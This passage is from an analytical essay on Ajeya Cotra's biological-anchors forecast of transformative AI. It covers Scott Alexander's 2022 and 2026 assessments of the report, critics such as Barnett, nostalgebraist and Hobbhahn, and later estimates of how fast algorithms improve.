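If both of Cotra's halving times are 2.5 years, a typical value, better methods and cheaper chips each narrow the gap by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.24 together. With Alexander's numbers, methods contribute 0.20 and chips 0.09, for a total of 0.29. The slower improvement in chips cancels more than two fifths of the gain from faster improvement in algorithms, and the tenfold lower spending limit then makes the date later.

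Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress, which Alexander does not mention changing, hid even more of the effect of his assumptions. On the medium-horizon anchor, algorithmic progress reaches its ceiling by 2035 at his rate instead of 2040. But by a rough calculation, even the reduced requirement is not affordable until about 2064 with his prices and budgets, so the faster progress does not change this anchor's date. Without the ceiling, and with his other inputs unchanged, the date would be about 2044.

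His rerun is therefore weak evidence of how sensitive the model is to its inputs. Moving them all in one direction would have produced very different results, as several people found later that year.

### An update of not literally zero

Alexander writes his conclusion with some dread ("Oh God oh God") because he does not consider himself qualified to assess this kind of research. Two things influenced him most.

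Christiano's table compares natural designs with human ones, and its estimates of nature's advantage span five orders of magnitude. Alexander doubts that these estimates are stable, since human solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now. But he found that the table made the whole exercise less mystical. Natural designs are usually better by some finite factor, so one can add that factor to the error bars.

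The error bars would have to be very wide, because Cotra's formula turns five orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the finished model into about nine for its training. Cotra avoided this by relying on Christiano's comparisons of energy use, which cover a much narrower range. The table makes it more reasonable to compare brains with machines, but it does little to determine the date.

The other influence was Shulman's view that new paradigms tend to appear once there is enough compute for them. This view matters more to the verdict because it answers Yudkowsky's objection about paradigm shifts. If the right method reliably appears when the hardware is ready, a forecast of hardware is a decent forecast of AI. Kosoy, Xu and Christiano had discussed whether this happens without settling it, and Alexander mostly assumes that it does.

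With both assumptions in hand, he awards Cotra's report "the coveted honor" of an update that is not literally zero. He does not try to say how large it should be. His earlier view was a blend of Metaculus, the expert survey and the opinions of individual people he trusted. Metaculus said 2040-something, the survey 2060-something and Cotra 2050-something, so her forecast was roughly the average of what he already believed. (Earlier in the post he gives the Metaculus median as 2052.)

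This leaves his worry about convergence unresolved. If people reach 2050 by copying each other or by choosing a date that is comfortably far away, then Cotra's agreement with them is no reason to be content with 2050. Alexander raises that possibility, looks at the data on Platt's law, and asks whether a forecast 32 years out differs enough from the pattern, but he doesn't answer the question.

Alexander thought the more interesting question was whether to move towards Yudkowsky's view, but Yudkowsky had declined to give a probability distribution. He thought that naming years was a harmful habit, that putting his intuitions into numbers might make them worse, and that AI timelines were bad for people's mental health. He conceded only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Alexander asked whether he was supposed to update towards "a black box with “EARLY” scrawled on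 it".

That is a reasonable complaint about how to do the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify leaving a forecast unchanged. Someone who trusts Yudkowsky at all can move their forecast a little earlier without knowing his exact probability curve. Yudkowsky had also given at least one number. Alexander mentions near the top of the post that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

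### Does the date matter?

Alexander's remaining defence is that moving to an earlier date would change nothing. He was already scared, and being more scared seemed bad. An earlier date might favour research that produces results in five years over research that takes thirty, but he thought funders would gladly support either. Anyone with a promising programme could email the people named in his post and expect a six- or seven-figure sum. He allowed that a more accurate date might redirect a little talent, which could make the question worth Open Philanthropy's time.

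The argument works for the case he describes, where money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, so nobody has to choose between the two kinds of research. It works much less well when time is scarce. A student deciding between a long doctorate and a job in the field this year should care whether AI is ten or thirty years away, and so should a foundation deciding how fast to spend its endowment. Alexander opens the post by explaining that Open Philanthropy has $20 billion, that its decisions matter and that Cotra's report will probably affect millions of dollars of funding.

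Comparing medians also understates the disagreement. Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, while a median of 2030 implies a 50% chance by 2030, about five times as high. For most practical purposes, the chance of transformative AI this decade matters more than the median.

The abundance of money also ended in November 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had become a large new donor to AI safety, went bankrupt. Before that, the fund had been offering prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI, including when it would arrive, so at least one funder evidently thought the answer would affect its grants.

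Alexander ends with an old joke in which a professor says that the sun will explode in five billion years, and a terrified student is relieved because she had misheard it as five million. In his version, the professor says five minutes, and the student is relieved that it isn't five seconds. Alexander likens Cotra to this second professor, because her forecast is good news compared with Yudkowsky's but should not reassure anyone.

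This is hard to fault as a warning against complacency, but it gives weaker support to the claim that there is no need to distinguish between the dates. Five minutes and five seconds are equivalent because nobody can do anything about the sun in either, but people can do a great deal in thirty years that they can't do in eight.

### Longer, wider or shorter?

One reader who commented under Alexander's post accepted Yudkowsky's argument about paradigm shifts but drew the opposite conclusion, that Cotra's date is a lower bound. The reader compared forecasting AI from the supply of FLOPs to forecasting fusion power from when engineers will be able to make the magnets at scale. The magnets are necessary, but they aren't the hard part. Karnofsky had defended the same report as a soft upper bound. He is right if the methods of 2020 are good enough, because new paradigms can then only bring the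 date forward. Otherwise, the wait could be longer than any calculation about compute implies.

Most of the year's other critics responded to Cotra's report, not Alexander's post. Matthew Barnett, who had tested Platt's law, published *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* on 24 February, the day after the post. He called the report useful but thought its final distribution was too narrow. Cotra had put a very wide distribution on the compute that a transformative model needs, but she had used single numbers for the trends that turn compute into a date, so the final distribution left out her uncertainty about those trends. Barnett had thought before 2020 that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not change his view much.

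He also thought Cotra's price trend was too fast, and that there was about an 80% chance her hardware milestones were too optimistic. A commenter pointed to another obstacle, the cost of chip factories, which doubles roughly every four years. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If that trend and normal economic growth both continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's entire economic output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces far more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

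Barnett leaned towards later dates, but his main point does not favour either direction. Someone observed in the replies that adding uncertainty to Cotra's distribution thickens both the early and late tails, which should raise the probability of AI by 2030.

In an exchange that followed, Karnofsky pointed out that Cotra had run a conservative version herself. In that version, prices halved every 3.5 years, further hardware improvement was limited to four orders of magnitude, and several other settings were cautious, yet it still gave a 50% chance by 2100. Barnett noted that 2100 is only barely in this century. It is also 35 years later than the date from Alexander's rerun, which used the same halving time.

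Karnofsky thought it was wrong to assume slower hardware progress without changing the other inputs, because developers would then put more effort into software. Barnett agreed that other inputs should change, but expected slower hardware progress to slow software progress too, since researchers would have less compute to test their ideas on. Shulman's view, which persuaded Alexander, supports Barnett, because if compute drives the discovery of new methods, a shortage of compute delays software as well as hardware.

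### Is it just Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a harsher criticism, later summarised on Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra's model is an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the exponential improvement in chips, will continue. If it does, the argument goes, somebody will eventually have enough compute for AI, even by a method as absurd as simulating half a billion years of evolution. Nostalgebraist tested this by varying how much chips improve in the model. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% in the main forecast, 52% with much smaller improvements and 34% with none.

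The programmer Dan Luu discussed these figures in an essay on the track record of futurists. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* shared the essay on 15 September and summarised its argument that futurists' poor record is evidence against long-range forecasts of this kind. Luu thought Cotra's model produced nonsense, because a sixfold improvement in chips seemed to raise the probability from 34% to 52%, while a further ten-thousandfold improvement added only 26 points.

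Christiano, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, attributed this to a misreading. The 34% was for 2020 computers with no improvement. The 52% was for chips 864 (144 × 6) times better, or about three orders of magnitude. Another four orders of magnitude brought the figure to 78%. Each order of magnitude therefore added about six points, as expected from a model that spreads its probability over some twenty of them. Luu corrected the essay.

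The correction answers Luu's charge of nonsense but not nostalgebraist's, because more than half of the 78% does depend on better chips. Christiano replied that seven orders of magnitude is an enormous range to vary an input over, that physics and ordinary engineering trends constrain the plausible values, and that the forecast for the next ten or twenty years changes much less. He thought the result came mostly from the broad spread of horizon lengths, which gives about 5% per order of magnitude of compute. He thought the most plausible objection was that one could look at current AI systems and judge that they were already close, followed by the opposite judgment.

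Nostalgebraist had added in passing that even the 34% was suspect, because it relied on Cotra's thinly researched forecast of algorithmic progress. That forecast was a second weak input to the model, and errors in it could make the predicted date too late as easily as too early.

### Earlier medians

In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She explained that August that she now pictured a lower bar, because AI that could automate AI research might be enough to set off the rest. She also thought that such a system might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. That requirement had been her main argument for long horizons, so dropping it made the short-horizon anchor, which requires less compute, more plausible. Neither reason has much to do with the paradigm shifts Yudkowsky expected, but they moved her toward his view within six months of Alexander's decision to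 keep his own estimate.

In late 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher who had planned to enter the FTX fund's competition, reran Cotra's model with his own inputs. He produced a best guess, an aggressive version, and a third version that partly accounted for factors the model leaves out, such as wars and pandemics.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Best guess | Aggressive | With outside factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
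| Halving time, compute required (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Halving time, price of compute (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Compute to run the model, relative to a brain | 10× | 0.3× | 0.1× | 0.6× |
| Weight on lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% | 40% |
| Weight on evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |

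These are dates by which somebody could afford the training run. Hobbhahn allowed up to four more years for developers to build the model and for it to affect the economy. He said he had collected his disagreements before seeing how they would change the forecast, and had not picked only the ones that shortened it.

Hobbhahn's best guess, like Alexander's rerun, assumes faster progress in algorithms and slower progress in chips than Cotra did, but it predicts transformative AI almost thirty years earlier than the rerun. Faster algorithmic progress explains only part of that gap. By 2036 it would reduce the required compute by a further factor of between 8 and 50, or less if Cotra's ceilings on such progress stayed in place. Hobbhahn also assumed that a transformative model would run on a third of a brain's computation, instead of ten times a brain's computation. In Cotra's formula, that change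 alone reduces the compute needed for training under the neural network anchors by a factor of about 500. This input also had the least evidence behind it, since it depends on how human engineering compares with nature's.

Like Barnett, Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the halving times. Astral Codex Ten quoted this criticism with approval in 2026.

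## The forecast revisited, 2023 to 2026

In Cotra's model, better AI does not speed up AI research. In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model in which AI systems gradually take over work on software, chips and the rest of the economy. He kept Cotra's distribution for the compute that training requires and got a median of 2043, compared with 2053 for her report by his estimate. Automation explains only part of the ten-year difference, because Davidson also allowed for larger budgets and for developers automating everything sooner by running their models on enormous amounts of hardware.

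The interactive version of Davidson's model had put full automation of the economy at 2040. In 2025 John Crox updated it and got about 2030. Using data from Epoch AI, he raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. He also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, because he guessed that the models of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. His figure of 2030 is an average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035.

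### One wrong parameter?

Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 and discussed Crox's numbers. He no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible, and thought informed opinion now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He was still impressed by the report. It had been right that progress would come from giant data centres and that researchers could express better methods as multiples of compute, an idea he had found deeply unintuitive when he first read it. Cotra had also come close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper.

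According to Alexander, Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She and Davidson expected training to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data showed a factor of 3.0. Real compute grew 3.6-fold a year, partly because developers ran training for longer, which neither model included. Together, these made effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year, while Alexander says the two forecasters expected 3.6-fold. He therefore uses 3.6 both for the actual growth in real compute and for the expected growth in effective compute. If both figures are correct, the forecasters expected real compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year.

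Alexander's comparison of 10.7 with 3.6 suggests a smaller gap than Crox's comparison of 12 with 2.5. Their estimates of actual growth hardly differ, since Crox only used a slightly higher figure for real compute. Their expected rates differ because Crox took his from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, while Alexander applies his to Cotra as well. A rate of 3.6 is about right for Cotra, because her inputs on the medium-horizon anchor imply average growth of about 3.3-fold a year from 2020 to 2040, with much faster growth before 2025 than after.

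A rough calculation shows how much each error matters. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34. If effective compute grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's level in 2020, it would reach the anchor's level in 21 years at 3.6-fold a year and in 11 years at 10.7-fold.

| Annual growth | Date with no ceiling on algorithmic gains | Date with a thousandfold ceiling |
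|---|---|---|
| As expected (compute 2.8×, algorithms 1.3×) | 2041 | 2041 |
| Compute corrected (3.6×, 1.3×) | 2037 | 2037 |
| Algorithms corrected (2.8×, 3.0×) | 2032 | 2039 |
| Both corrected (3.6×, 3.0×) | 2031 | 2035 |

Alexander concludes that misjudging one parameter can ruin a whole project, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. The middle column supports him, but his claim holds only if one also lifts a cap he doesn't mention. Cotra capped the gain from better algorithms at about a thousandfold for this anchor, and algorithms that improve threefold a year reach that cap in a little over six years. With the cap in place, correcting algorithmic progress brings the date forward by only two years, less than correcting compute does.

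Crox's results also fit the claim less well than Alexander suggests. Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers moved Davidson's forecast to 2030, but the growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a much lower estimate of the compute required, the quantity the biological anchors were supposed to provide.

Alexander attributes the error to Cotra's relying mostly on a study of image classifiers. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. With no ceiling, the date in the illustration would have moved from 2041 to 2037 if Cotra had used the study's rate of about 1.7-fold a year unchanged.

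### Alexander's marks for the critics

Many people had objected to the stranger anchors. Alexander thought these objections mattered little, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

Alexander thought all three of Cotra's horizon lengths were off by at least an order of magnitude. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take a person. By early 2026 models could handle tasks of several hours without being human-level AI, so he ruled out the short horizon. He doubted that AI would need a horizon of years, since people do valuable work at AI labs without staying that long. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself.

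This argument is confused because Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, while METR measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can do. Models trained largely to predict the next word can now work for hours. If anything, that is evidence that training on short horizons carries over to long tasks, which would make the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

Alexander gave Yudkowsky a mixed assessment. Yudkowsky had expected a paradigm shift, and Alexander saw none. He counted only two points in the history of AI when growth sped up. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra had taken into account. The length of tasks AI could complete began to grow faster around 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Alexander thought this second change was too small to be the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.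 But Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better first, so AI would come early either way. Alexander judged this "basically on the mark". That is a little generous, because although Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late, in 2021 he suspected that scaled-up GPT models, the route by which AI actually advanced, would stall not far beyond GPT-3.

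Alexander called nostalgebraist "spiritually correct" for seeing that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses, even though nostalgebraist worried about the wrong guess, Moore's law. He also praised Hobbhahn for expecting faster algorithms and for objecting to the fixed values in Cotra's model. The model had given less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as the median view in 2026 expected, and Alexander thought a more formal sensitivity analysis might have exposed the problem. He criticized people who dismissed all such forecasts as hype, or who took their uncertainty as a reason to relax, when AI could also arrive earlier than forecast.

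### Were reasoning models a new paradigm?

In a reply on LessWrong, a user rejected the idea that absurd anchors do no harm when they cancel out. The user's example is an estimate of the number of American car dealerships, made by multiplying five guessed quantities. If each guess is off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer should be within a factor of five, but one guess with no connection to reality spoils the whole product.

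The reply then gives the example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens sharing their technology. A prime minister would not be comforted to hear that these two possibilities cancel out, since anyone who came up with them probably can't be trusted with the other 80%. This is a fair reason to distrust Cotra's method of generating anchors. It is weaker evidence against the medium-horizon anchor, which doesn't depend on estimates about nematodes and has a separate argument for it.

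The reply also argued that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress sped up anyway, because developers had found another way to use compute. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that much of this gain was a one-off. Developers had built reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and had at first used almost no compute for that stage. Letting a model think for longer also soon costs more than hiring a person.

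According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration around the same time on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

Comparing individual models helps locate the source. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability, however, and o3 scored 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's published losses that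 almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, with the exception of GPT-4.5, a larger model. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed pretraining loss still rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

Alexander argued that reasoning models did little to make Cotra's date wrong, because their effect was probably small and was on a parameter she was not measuring. The second reason seems to support the opposite conclusion, because progress from a source outside her model would make its date too late. He has a stronger case that reasoning models were not a new paradigm, since developers still pretrain them in much the same way and then add a stage. But the change was much more abrupt than the steady halving that Cotra assumed.

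### The same spreadsheet, twenty years earlier

Yudkowsky's view of the report had not softened by 2025. In an exchange on LessWrong that year, he wrote that sponsoring and citing it reflected badly on Open Philanthropy, more than on Cotra. He thought his own critique had had roughly no effect on the foundation. He would not have objected if the foundation had labelled the report as obviously wrong but possibly useful to somebody later.

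Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, did find Cotra's model useful. He recalled changing each parameter in her spreadsheet at the time to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method gives 2030 as easily as 2050, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and look for parameters to match. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, not the other way around, though he agreed that intuition still played a central part.

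Kokotajlo had long argued that Cotra's estimates of the required compute were much too high, so he too got an early date by changing more than the assumptions about algorithms. His result counts in favour of her framework, which let him state where he disagreed and work out the consequences. It also shows how much the forecast depended on who chose the inputs.

A reader of Alexander's post suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had got the rate of algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into the details. He said there was very little research on algorithmic progress in 2020, and that even if she had rounded up the main study's figure, her date would still have been far too late. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update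 listed about five reasons for an earlier date, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she evidently had other ways to reach one. The reader conceded, though, that she had published the update before ChatGPT made such dates respectable.

Cotra had largely anticipated the spending in the investment boom that ChatGPT set off, though another reader thought the boom was a reason to judge her forecast somewhat leniently. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, which implies about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the size of the largest runs that year.

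### How fast do algorithms improve?

Alexander's correction uses a rate of threefold a year, which matches a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, estimates about sixfold. Other estimates range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

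At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that core algorithms, excluding the Transformer and its tuning, have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the rate Cotra assumed. Its author attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to changes, such as reasoning, that are hard to express as efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data by training small models on combinations of each year's public methods and datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

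The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. It tracks how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability has fallen, whereas Cotra needed the rate for a level that nobody had reached. Matching an existing level is probably easier, since developers can train on the outputs of stronger models.

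| Source | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.3× | Core algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer |
| Patel and Han | 1.9×, if the two gains multiply | Public methods and data, small models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | Capability across many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | All training, including reinforcement learning |
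| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Matching existing capabilities, 2023 to 2025 |

A broad measure suits Cotra's purpose better than a narrow one, because a reduction in the compute required affects the date in the same way whether it comes from better data or a better network. But the broad measures are also the least certain. The Epoch AI reviewer says his best guess might change with what he had for breakfast. One of his earlier papers assumed that all labs have equally good software, and a critic argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

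Another problem with treating algorithms and compute as separate multipliers, as Cotra did, is that some algorithmic improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, a Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that from 2017 to 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient at the growing scale of the largest runs, but only 155 times more efficient at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The larger figure depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

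If these results hold up, growth in compute caused part of the error that Alexander blames on algorithms. They also support Shulman's 2021 argument that more hardware leads to better software, and Xu's picture, in which new algorithms keep improving at levels of compute where old ones stall. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. If they do, he thinks the effect is small, because compute grows little between measurements.

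### The models of 2026 in 2020 terms

Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods, so comparing them with current models requires adjusting for six years of algorithmic progress. An illustrative training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about a quarter of the compute that Cotra's budget for 2025 would have bought.

At threefold a year, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is worth about 7 × 10^28 in 2020 terms, which is seven times the lifetime anchor's median and less than a hundredth of the short-horizon median. At sixfold a year, it is worth about 5 × 10^30, roughly half the short-horizon median. The medium-horizon median is 400,000 times the first figure and 6,000 times the second. Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year gives 6 × 10^27 to 10^36, which includes the median of every anchor except long horizon and evolution. That range is too wide to say with much confidence which anchors the models of 2026 have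 passed.

Cotra now works at METR, where she has been studying whether AI progress is speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's pretraining losses for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

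Loss may be falling faster partly because OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In November 2026, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, made a similar point about capability scores. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, possibly because each company made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning at a different time. If so, one should not expect the rate to keep doubling.

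Mowshowitz quoted Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection about compute in 2021. One can extend the trend in loss or compute into the future, but that doesn't show at what level of either AI would become transformative.

Influential forecasts still extend such trend lines. According to the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and Alexander helped write, AI should be able to complete tasks by 2027 that would take a person years. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this scenario and extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured inside the company and 41 times longer than those Google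 measured. The scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times longer than either company's. If task lengths double about every five months, as Alexander estimated in early 2026, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of roughly two years. The delay could be longer, because Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.
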